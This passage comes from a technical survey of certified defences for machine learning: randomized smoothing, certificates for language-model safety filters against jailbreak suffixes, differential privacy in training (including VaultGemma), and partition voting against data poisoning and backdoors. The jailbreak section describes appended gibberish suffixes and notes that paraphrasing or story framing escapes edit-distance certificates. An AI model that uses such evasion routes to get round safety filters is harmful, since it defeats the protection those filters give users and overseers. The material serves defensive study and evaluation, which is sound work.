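As the photograph moves towards the boundary, "refer" loses votes. After a shift of 1.0, the centre of the noisy copies is a third of a standard deviation from the boundary, and 63% of the copies get "refer". At 1.16 the centre reaches the boundary and the vote is tied. No other classifier that gives "refer" 99% of the votes at the original photograph can lose them faster, so "refer" keeps its majority for any shift shorter than 1.16, in any direction.

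This treats all votes against "refer" as votes for a single rival. When there are many labels, a separate upper limit on the runner-up's share can give a larger radius.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for any shift longer than the radius, there is some f with the same vote shares whose majority would change. The vote shares alone therefore can't justify a larger radius. But a real network is rarely as unfavourable as the half-space, so the smoothed classifier may withstand larger changes than its certificate covers. Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, presents the DSRS method as the first to refute the common belief that certificates are inherently loose if they treat the network as a black box.

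### Confidence, abstention and cost

Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p equals 1. If all n copies get the label "refer", the best lower limit on p is α^(1/n), which caps the radius for every f. The table below shows the cap for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies, all "refer" | Lower limit p | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
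| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Going from 100,000 to a million copies raises the cap by only about 0.26. Doubling σ doubles the cap, but the extra noise makes the images harder to classify.

The failure probability α applies to each certificate separately and covers only errors caused by unlucky noise samples. If the hospital certifies 10,000 photographs at α = 0.001, it should expect at most ten false certificates.

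The certificate also concerns g, which the hospital can only estimate. When its program classifies an altered photograph, it draws new noise, and the prediction routine has its own probability α of returning a label other than g's. The routine can also abstain, and an attacker can make it do so with a change just inside the certified radius that splits the votes almost evenly. The certificate rules out a wrong label for such a change (up to the failure probability) but doesn't guarantee an answer. The hospital could send these cases to a dermatologist, but an attacker could then create a lot of extra work.

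Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds on a graphics processor to certify one ImageNet photograph using 100,000 noisy copies. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for certifying 50,000 such images at over 1,500 processor-hours. Prediction without a radius is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, although the program abstained on 12% of the images. Using 10,000 copies reduced abstentions to 1%.

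*RRISE* replaces most of the sampling with a second network that predicts the vote shares directly. A one-time calibration then turns the network's predictions into radii that hold with high probability. The failure probability means something different here than when each image is sampled afresh, which requires no assumption about where the image came from. Calibration of this kind normally gives an error rate for new images from the same source as the calibration images, and an image chosen by an attacker may not meet that condition.

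### Results on ImageNet

Noisy photographs differ greatly from the ones used to train ordinary classifiers, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) avoided this special training by passing each noisy copy through a denoiser and then through an ordinary classifier. The proof still holds because f can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. Their denoiser was a diffusion model, a type of network that learns by removing noise from images and is normally used to generate them.

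| ℓ2 change | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Best other method in the 2022 comparison | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

All these figures are certified accuracies, each for the noise level that gives the best result at that radius. At a radius of 0.5, the denoiser also raised ordinary accuracy from 67% to 82.8%, about six points below what the same classifier achieves without noise. This gain disappears at larger radii, which need more noise. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model then adds content that was not in the original and sometimes produces a picture of the wrong class. They remove the noise in a single step because the usual procedure of many small steps gives sharper pictures but also adds such content.

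The method is slow. Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying takes 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32, and each certificate uses 10,000 noisy copies. One certificate therefore takes about four hours if the 1.5 seconds applies to each copy, or about eight minutes if it applies to a whole batch.

Later papers have mostly refined these methods. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests denoising in several steps on ImageNet, using the same diffusion model and classifier. The additional steps lowered ordinary accuracy. Taking five votes per noisy copy instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy further. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the images the classifier was trained on. In its comparison on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.75, a method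 that trains on noisy images certified 96.9%, against 90.2% for a pretrained denoiser, so denoising is not always the best choice.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula based on a linear approximation of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification nearly ten times as fast. Denoising had already beaten standard smoothing by 22 points on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, so this comparison doesn't establish a new record. The 71.1% is the level reached in 2022, and later methods may have passed it.

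### Why large images are a problem for ℓ∞

With Gaussian noise, the vote share certifies the prediction against exactly the changes within an ℓ2 ball. Changing all d values of an image by s moves it an ℓ2 distance of s√d, so an ℓ2 radius R covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d. The table converts the ℓ2 radius of 1.16 to an ℓ∞ radius.

| Image | Number of values d | ℓ∞ change covered |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's 28 by 28 grey image | 784 | 10.6/255 |
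| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 5.4/255 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 in colour | 150,528 | 0.76/255 |

For ImageNet, the certificate doesn't cover a change of one level in every value. Covering a change of 8/255 in every value would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2 and, with p = 0.99, noise with a standard deviation of 5.2 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. At a standard deviation of 1.0, the ordinary accuracy of the classifier of Cohen and colleagues had already fallen to 44%.

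A larger image of the same scene tolerates more noise, which can at best keep the ℓ∞ radius from shrinking as resolution increases. If each pixel becomes four, averaging them halves the noise, so σ can double, but √d doubles too.

On small images smoothing can still compete with bound propagation. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 91.2%. That radius covers every ℓ∞ change of 2/255. Against such changes, the best network in the earlier table of certified training had a certified accuracy of 66.04% and an ordinary accuracy of 83.54%. The smoothed classifier offers about the same protection with roughly half as many mistakes on unaltered images. However, it was pretrained on a much larger dataset, and each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies of the image.

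At 8/255 the comparison reverses. The smoothed classifier would need a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.74, but its certified accuracy already falls to 35.5% at a radius of 1.0. Bound propagation certified 35.49% for the full 8/255.

Smoothing can also certify predictions against changes that no pixel distance describes well, if the random noise is the same kind of change. Li reports a certified accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet against any brightness change of up to 40%, which would be a very large ℓ2 distance. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the argument to other kinds of noise, including random changes to training labels.

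### Certificates for text

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A certificate for text can cover attacks that insert, delete or substitute up to a fixed number of tokens.

The usual concern is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. An attacker might append 20 tokens of apparent gibberish that a search program has found to work. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) defend against such additions with a procedure called erase-and-check. The procedure removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. It runs the full prompt and every shortened version through a safety filter, a classifier that labels prompts as safe or harmful, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

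If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt. So if the filter flags the original, the procedure is guaranteed to reject every such attack. The share of harmful prompts with a certificate therefore equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% on 520 prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 prompts with DistilBERT, a small classifier they fine-tuned for the task. These figures hold for any d, but a larger d requires more checks and makes false alarms more likely.

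The number of checks depends mainly on where the attacker may put the tokens. For a received prompt of 20 tokens and a budget of six, there are 6 shortened versions if the additions come at the end, 105 if they form one block anywhere, and 60,459 if they can be scattered through the text. The measurements with DistilBERT reflect this growth:

| Where the tokens may go | Budget | Safe prompts rejected | Time per prompt |
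|---|---|---|---|
| One block anywhere | 10 | 1.7% | 0.28 s |
| One block anywhere | 30 | 1.7% | 0.30 s |
| Scattered | 2 | 0% | 0.32 s |
| Scattered | 4 | 0% | 4.59 s |
| Scattered | 6 | 0.8% | 28.11 s |

When Llama 2 was the filter and the budget was 20 tokens at the end, the procedure rejected about 3% of safe prompts. All these false-alarm rates come from prompts that ChatGPT wrote, so the rates could be quite different in a service with real users. The DistilBERT test set also had only 120 of these prompts, so a rate of 0.8% is one prompt. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions took 0.03 seconds and still caught over 90% of attacks with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, but this shortcut doesn't provide a certificate.

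Erase-and-check covers only added tokens. If the attacker replaces a word of the harmful prompt, none of the shortened versions matches the original. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) covers all three kinds of edit by returning to the majority vote. It classifies many copies of a text, each with a random selection of tokens deleted. Suppose each token is deleted with probability 0.9 and an attacker has substituted r tokens. All r of them are deleted with probability 0.9ʳ, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. If the original gets its label in 99% of the copies, the altered text gets it in at least 0.99 − (1 − 0.9ʳ). For six substitutions this is 52%, so the label keeps its majority, but for seven the guarantee falls to 47%. With a deletion rate of one half, the same vote couldn't certify even one substitution.

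High deletion rates leave the classifier with little text. At a rate of 90%, for example, it sees only about 20 tokens of a 200-token text. Long texts tolerate this better than short ones, so AdaptDel raises the rate with the length of the text. In tests on reviews, spam and unreliable news, this increased the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier methods and reduced ordinary accuracy by at most two points. Each certificate took 4,000 samples. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that amounts to only about five more edits, because each further substitution multiplies the number of permitted texts by more than a million.

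*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies a similar vote to jailbreaks, with each copy of the prompt keeping a fixed number of its meaningful tokens. If 5 of 100 such tokens come from an attacker, a sample of 10 contains none of them 58% of the time, and a sample of 50 only 3% of the time. A larger sample gives the classifier more context but weakens the certificate.

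SmoothLLM, another defence, changes random characters in copies of the prompt and takes a vote on whether the model's responses show a jailbreak. Its original guarantee assumes that an attacker's suffix stops working once at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this assumption with a probability fitted to how easily observed suffixes break. This is more realistic, but because it is based on known attacks, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who finds a sturdier suffix. The certificates of Kumar and Huang, by contrast, hold for every edit within the budget.

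None of these budgets covers paraphrasing, because rewriting a harmful request in other words, or as a scene from a story, may keep its meaning while changing nearly every token. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. A small edit can also change the meaning. Inserting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence, and a certificate for one insertion then guarantees the same label when the label should change. A larger budget would not solve the problem. With 20 substitutions, an attacker can turn a 20-token request into any other text of that length, including a harmless one, so a filter certified against 20 substitutions would have to give every such text the same label.

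## Differential privacy as a limit on the influence of one record

Randomized smoothing adds noise to an image so that a small change to the image can't change the result of the vote. Differential privacy applies a similar idea to training. The hospital adds noise while it trains its model, so that no single photograph can affect the model much. This limits what anyone can learn about one record from the trained model, whether they use membership inference, reconstruction or any other attack.

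### The definition

Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised training program M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For example, S could be the set of parameters θ that would lead a particular attacker to conclude that a patient's photograph was in the data. The limit also holds when D and D′ are swapped.

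For example, suppose the hospital wants to publish the number of photographs labelled "refer". Adding or removing one photograph changes this number by at most 1. The hospital adds random noise z from a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−ε|z|). Moving the centre of this distribution by 1 changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, so the published number satisfies the definition with δ = 0. Near and Darais (2023) point out in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for NIST, that the noise is equally large whether the count is 20 or 20 million. Statistics about large groups therefore lose little accuracy.

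The term δ allows the probability of an outcome to exceed the limit by a small amount. Near and Darais give the example of a program that picks one of 10,000 patients at random and publishes that patient's whole file, which satisfies the definition with δ = 1/10,000. A useful δ is therefore far below one divided by the number of records.

The guarantee also covers anything that people later compute from the output without going back to the data. Once the hospital has trained θ privately, doctors can query the model any number of times, and an attacker can copy all its parameters, without weakening the guarantee.

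### A guessing game

Suppose an observer wants to know whether one patient's photograph was in D. She knows every other photograph in D and every detail of the training program, and before she sees the model she considers it 50% likely that the photograph was included. Seeing θ multiplies her odds by the probability of θ with the photograph divided by its probability without it. If δ = 0, this ratio is at most e^ε. For ε = 1, her odds rise from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, a probability of about 73%.

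| ε | Largest factor e^ε | Highest belief, starting at 50% | Highest belief, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less. At ε = 8, however, the guarantee alone would let an observer go from being almost certain that the patient was absent to being almost certain that she was present.

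### One step of DP-SGD

In ordinary training, one unusual photograph can have a very large gradient and pull the parameters a long way. DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, limits this pull and then hides what remains of it under noise. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch. Each record enters it with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient for each record separately. If it is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C. This is called clipping.
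3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters.
5. Add the step's privacy loss to the running total, and stop training before the total exceeds the chosen ε and δ.

The table below works through a model with two parameters, a batch of three photographs and C = 1.

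| Photograph | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | (−0.6, 0.2) |
| Sum | (2.7, 3.8) | | (0.3, 0.6) |

Removing photograph 1 would shift the unclipped sum by a distance of 5, but removing any photograph shifts the clipped sum by at most 1. Suppose σ = 4 and the noise happens to be (−2.5, 3.4). The noisy sum is then (−2.2, 4.0). Dividing by an expected batch size of 3 and multiplying by a step size of 0.1 gives about (−0.07, 0.13), which the program subtracts from θ. Without noise it would have subtracted (0.01, 0.02).

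In this tiny batch, the noise overwhelms the data and even reverses the direction of the first change. Larger batches avoid this because the noise stays the same size while the sum of the gradients grows. If the clipped gradients of 100 photographs all point in the same direction, their sum can have a length of 100.

Clipping and noise both make it harder to learn from rare cases. Clipping cut photograph 1's gradient by four fifths, and if that photograph shows an unusual kind of mole, few other photographs will make up for the loss. Near and Darais show that classifiers trained with differential privacy on United States census data were much more accurate for the majority race than for all other races combined, at every ε they plotted.

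### Sampling and repeated steps

Suppose the hospital runs 1,000 steps with σ = 4 and q = 0.01, so each batch contains about 100 of its 10,000 photographs. If an observer knew that a photograph was in a particular batch, that step would have ε = 1 and δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. But the photograph has a 99% chance of being left out of the batch. Random sampling therefore lowers the step's ε to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), which is about 0.017 here, and multiplies its δ by q.

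Privacy loss accumulates over repeated steps. The simplest rule, basic composition, adds up the values of ε and δ, which always gives a valid limit but usually a very loose one. In some steps the noise makes the photograph's presence look more likely, and in others less likely, so the evidence partly cancels out. The advanced composition theorem accounts for this, and its total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps when each step's ε is small. Privacy accountants, the programs used in practice to calculate the total, get a still lower figure by tracking the distribution of the privacy loss rather than a single worst case per step.

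| Calculation for the same 1,000 steps | Total ε | Total δ |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, ignoring the sampling | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| Addition, with sampling | 17 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Advanced composition, with sampling | 2.9 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tracking the whole distribution | about 0.3 | 10⁻⁵ |

All four rows describe the same training run with the same noise, so a developer can report a lower ε than a competitor just by using a better privacy accountant. The reduction from sampling holds only if the program draws its batches the way the calculation assumes.

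The choice of δ also affects the reported ε. Near and Darais give an example in zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant that measures privacy loss with a single number, ρ. A guarantee with ρ = 0.1 can appear as ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻², or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. They ask developers to report the original parameters so others can convert them to ε at a common δ.

Composition also applies to separate releases. If the hospital trains a new model on the same patients every year, with ε = 1 each time, the limit for ten models under basic composition is ε = 10.

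### What counts as one record

The unit of privacy is whatever may differ between two neighbouring datasets. Near and Darais consider it more important in many ways than ε. If the unit is one photograph and a patient contributed five, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each photograph becomes ε = 5 for the patient. An observer who starts at 50% could then reach 99.3% instead of 73%. When δ is not zero, it grows faster than the number of records. (The same rule for groups of records makes differential privacy useful against poisoning.)

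Duplicates cause the same problem. If a photograph is saved twice under different file names, removing one copy leaves the other in the data, and the guarantee for one record provides little information about the effect of removing both. Deleting exact copies before training helps, but two photographs of the same mole taken on the same day are nearly as revealing and harder to detect.

The hospital can instead make the patient the unit of privacy. One way is to keep at most k photographs per patient, which requires k times as much noise for the same ε. Another is to sample patients rather than photographs and clip each patient's combined gradient. Near and Darais note that a limit that resets each day protects what someone does on one day but not a habit. Similarly, protecting single taxi trips doesn't hide where a regular passenger lives.

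The definition of neighbouring datasets can vary even for the same unit of privacy. If D′ may replace a record, rather than only add or remove one, the clipped sum can change by 2C instead of C. Some developers use a third definition, in which a blank replaces the record so that the size of the dataset stays fixed.

For text, people often can't agree on a natural unit of privacy. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* uses one user as the unit for Enron's emails and one example for a collection of mathematical web pages. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) discusses a finding by Brown and colleagues that differential privacy does not fully match what people expect when their words become training data. One reason is that the unit is hard to choose. For example, six colleagues may mention an employee's illness in their emails, and removing everything the employee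 wrote would leave those emails in place.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with one billion parameters, trained from scratch with DP-SGD. The guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences. Each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 sequences, so a given sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a given batch. This low probability is why a noise multiplier of only 0.61 was enough. The large batches required 2,048 of Google's TPU chips.

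δ is about one divided by the number of sequences. The definition alone would allow a program with that δ to publish a randomly chosen sequence. Near and Darais are less concerned about this for guarantees converted from certain other variants of differential privacy, which rule out such a complete failure.

The table below compares VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

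| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.78% | 39.09% | 11.24% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.34% | 61.04% | 39.75% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.10% | 47.91% | 6.00% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of privacy, because Gemma 3 belongs to a later generation and VaultGemma was trained on the data of Gemma 2. Still, a large gap on TriviaQA is to be expected from a method that limits learning from rare text. In a blog post introducing the model, *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can generally learn facts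 that occur in many. The quoted wording overstates the guarantee, because ε = 2 allows the probability of an answer to change by a factor of up to 7.4.

The developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate record. For seven copies of one sequence, the general rule for groups gives a weaker guarantee, with ε = 14 and δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

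Two tests of memorisation illustrate the difference. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples from the training data, gave VaultGemma 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of 14,460 passages exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of similar size and 10.9% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8%.

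Diwan and colleagues couldn't confirm that these passages were in VaultGemma's training data. However, one completion was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance. The result doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers single sequences and not text that occurs many times. It also doesn't show exactly how much differential privacy helped, since the other models also differ from VaultGemma in size or training data.

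Researchers still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining in 2026. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) includes it to examine whether private pretraining changes how a model responds to sensitive data in later training. Much recent work applies differential privacy only to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. For example, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) fine-tunes a model that suggests code to programmers.

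### Population facts, errors and prompts

Differential privacy limits how much any one record in the data can affect what a model reveals, but it doesn't keep general facts secret. Suppose the hospital's model shows that moles with a certain outline are usually dangerous. An insurer who sees such a mole on a customer's arm can draw the same conclusion whether or not the customer's photograph was in D. Hiding this pattern would defeat the purpose of training the model.

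The guarantee also doesn't make the model's answers correct, and the noise can make them worse. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and then had it write articles on given topics. A second language model split each generated article into single claims and checked them against the original article. The table shows the average share of supported claims for topics whose articles were not in GPT-J's original training data.

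| Training | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9% | 52.1% |

On the AI articles, fine-tuning with ε = 8 produced no gain over the original model. Many of these articles concern products that didn't exist when GPT-J was trained, so the model had to learn about them from a few new records. In further experiments, a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. The differences from ordinary fine-tuning are small but statistically significant, except for ε = 16 on the AI articles. Human annotators also found more unsupported claims in the private model's output, so it tended to make false statements where it lacked knowledge.

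The guarantee covers the records in D, not what people submit to the model later. If a doctor submits a new photograph and the hospital logs it, private training doesn't protect that photograph. It doesn't protect the stored training data either. Near and Darais point out that a leak of the raw data would nullify the guarantee.

### The dispute over large values of ε

Near and Darais describe a consensus that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases, but many organisations use values between 1 and 20. Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a privacy vendor's summary of the final guidelines, says that values above 10, for example, may not protect people meaningfully, especially people with unusual data.

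The argument for larger values of ε is that the definition assumes an extremely well-informed attacker. The observer in the guessing game knows every other photograph, and the usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes she also sees the noisy result of every step. Real attackers typically know less and see only the finished model. A smaller ε can also greatly reduce accuracy, and an organisation that can't accept the loss may train with no protection. Even at ε = 8, clipping limits the influence of an unusual record. Near and Darais accept that larger values may be useful in some situations.

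However, they cite experiments in which values near the top of the range did not always provide meaningful privacy. The argument itself also has a problem, because at ε = 8 the proof doesn't rule out an observer becoming almost certain. Any confidence that patients are safe therefore has to come from the failure of known attacks, and this evidence has the same weaknesses as testing for robustness. A hospital might reasonably prefer ε = 8 to ordinary training, but it shouldn't tell patients that identifying them is mathematically impossible.

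Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final guidelines, told NIST that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". Before it sees how accurate each model is, the hospital can at least decide how much an observer may learn. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever ε gives the accuracy it wants.

### The dispute over public pretraining data

A model that has already learned to recognise shapes and textures from public photographs needs to learn less from the hospital's patients. Developers therefore often pretrain on public data without noise and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) selects a mixture of public sources to suit the private task, then fine-tunes a small language model on the Enron emails. At ε = 1, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts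 text, by about 13% compared with an equal mixture of the sources. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant loss of what GPT-J had learned in pretraining when they fine-tuned it privately.

Sinha and colleagues object that this leaves most of the training data unprotected. A model may have memorised someone's address during pretraining, and private fine-tuning doesn't erase it. Calling the finished model "private" can create a false sense of security. *How to DP-fy ML* adds that the distinction between public and private text is unclear. People may have posted a message for a few friends, or someone else may have posted it without their consent.

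Another problem arises if some of the private records were already in the pretraining data. Pretraining used those records without added noise, so the fine-tuning guarantee does not cover their total influence. The overlap also makes private fine-tuning look more accurate than it is. Ramesh and colleagues chose GPT-J because its pretraining data are public and end in 2020, and tested it on articles written later. Few developers of current models publish enough about their data for anyone to repeat this check.

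Both sides can agree that differential privacy covers exactly the data that a developer puts through the private procedure. For the hospital, public pretraining is a sensible choice if its patients' photographs have never been online and it claims protection only for its own 10,000 patients. For a general language model, most of the people who could be harmed are in the pretraining data, so protecting only the fine-tuning data doesn't help them. VaultGemma's low scores show how much performance a model currently loses when the pretraining data is protected too.

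### Checking a claim of differential privacy

In 2025, NIST published the final version of the 2023 draft, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), as Special Publication 800-226. The draft arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, with ε at the top and the unit of privacy just below. Further down are the correctness of the algorithm, the accuracy and bias of its results, security, and data collection. Each part depends on those beneath it, so an evaluator has to check them all. Near and Darais also recommend well-tested software libraries over new code, because small mistakes can break the guarantee.

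The following table applies some of these checks to VaultGemma.

| Question | Answer for VaultGemma |
|---|---|
| What are ε and δ? | At most 2.0 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| What is the unit? | One sequence of 1,024 tokens, with repeats counted separately |
| How may neighbouring datasets differ? | A blank replaces one sequence |
| How did the developers calculate the loss? | With an accountant from Google's own library that tracks the distribution of the loss |
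| What did privacy cost? | Published scores, but no ordinary model with the same size and data |
| Did they use the data in any other way? | They reused a tokenizer built without differential privacy |

An evaluator who looked only at ε = 2 could overlook the last row. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and its developers choose the vocabulary by analysing a large amount of text. VaultGemma's vocabulary has 256,000 entries. If the text used to choose it overlaps with the training data, the vocabulary could reveal something about that data that the guarantee doesn't cover, though the leak is probably small.

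## Limiting poisoned data by splitting it among many models

An attacker can add many false records to the hospital's training data at once and choose them to do as much damage as possible. An obvious defence is to delete unusual-looking records before training. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated how much damage an attacker can still do after those records are deleted.

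One defence is designed for an attacker who can add records but can't change existing ones. It discards every record that lies too far from the centre of its class and trains a simple classifier on the rest. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the calculated upper limit on test error was about 7%, even if the attacker added false records equal to 30% of the real ones.

This limit depends on two assumptions. The error on the training data must be close to the error on new data, and deleting outliers must not remove genuine records that matter to the model, such as photographs of a rare kind of mole. The 7% figure also holds only if the defender knows the true centre of each class. If the defender calculates the centres from data that already include the false records, the attacker can shift them and raise the error to 40%. The limit applies to the average error, so it doesn't protect the diagnosis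 of any particular mole.

Outliers are also hard to recognise. In a CIFAR-10 test in *Witches' Brew* (2020), a filter that deleted 500 images caught 248 poisoned ones on average, while random deletion would have caught 200.

### One model for each part of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, don't try to find the false records. They limit how many models each record can influence:

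1. A fixed rule assigns every record to one of k parts. For images, the program adds up the pixel values, divides by k and uses the remainder as the number of the part.
2. The program trains one model on each part, without access to the others.
3. All k models vote on a new image, and the label with the most votes wins. A fixed order of the labels settles ties.

The rule that assigns a record to a part must depend only on that record. If the program assigned records to parts in turn, inserting one record at the front would move all the others to a different part. Training must also give the same model whenever a part has the same contents, so Levine and Feizi sort the records and fix the random seeds. They also had to correct some existing code that scaled images using averages over the whole training set, because one false record could influence every model through those averages.

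Suppose the hospital adds a third label, "retake", for blurred photographs and splits its 10,000 records into 100 parts. For one photograph, 70 models vote "refer", 20 vote "harmless" and 10 vote "retake". Inserting or deleting a record changes one part, so it can change at most one vote. The attacker does most damage by turning a "refer" vote into a "harmless" vote, which reduces the lead by two. After 25 such changes the vote is 45 to 45, and "refer" still wins if ties go in its favour. A 26th change makes it 44 to 46. In general, the vote tolerates

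⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

insertions and deletions, where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and a rival, and t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise. With several rivals, the smallest of these values counts. If ties went to "harmless" in the example, the vote would tolerate only 24 changes.

Replacing a record can count as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The new photograph may have a different pixel sum and so be assigned to a different part, which means the replacement can change two votes. A certificate for 25 insertions or deletions therefore covers only 12 replacements. Changing only the label does not change the pixel sum, so under this rule it affects a single part.

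The proof holds whatever the false records contain, even if the attacker knows the assignment rule and aims each record at a particular part. It also holds if the original dataset is already poisoned. If the hospital's data include 25 inserted records, the certificate shows that models trained without them would have given this photograph the same label.

The same reasoning helps against backdoors. Suppose a photograph with a white square in the corner is labelled "harmless", and the certificate covers more false records than the attacker inserted. Models trained on clean data would then have given the same label. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this guarantee protects the hospital only if the square can't fool a cleanly trained model by itself. Ruling that out also requires a defence for the input, such as added noise.

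### More parts, weaker models

Even a unanimous vote among k models can tolerate at most k/2 changes. Tolerating many false records therefore requires splitting the data into many parts, which leaves each model fewer records to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and photographs of German traffic signs. The last column gives the largest number of insertions and deletions at which at least half of the test images still had a certified correct label.

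| Data | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

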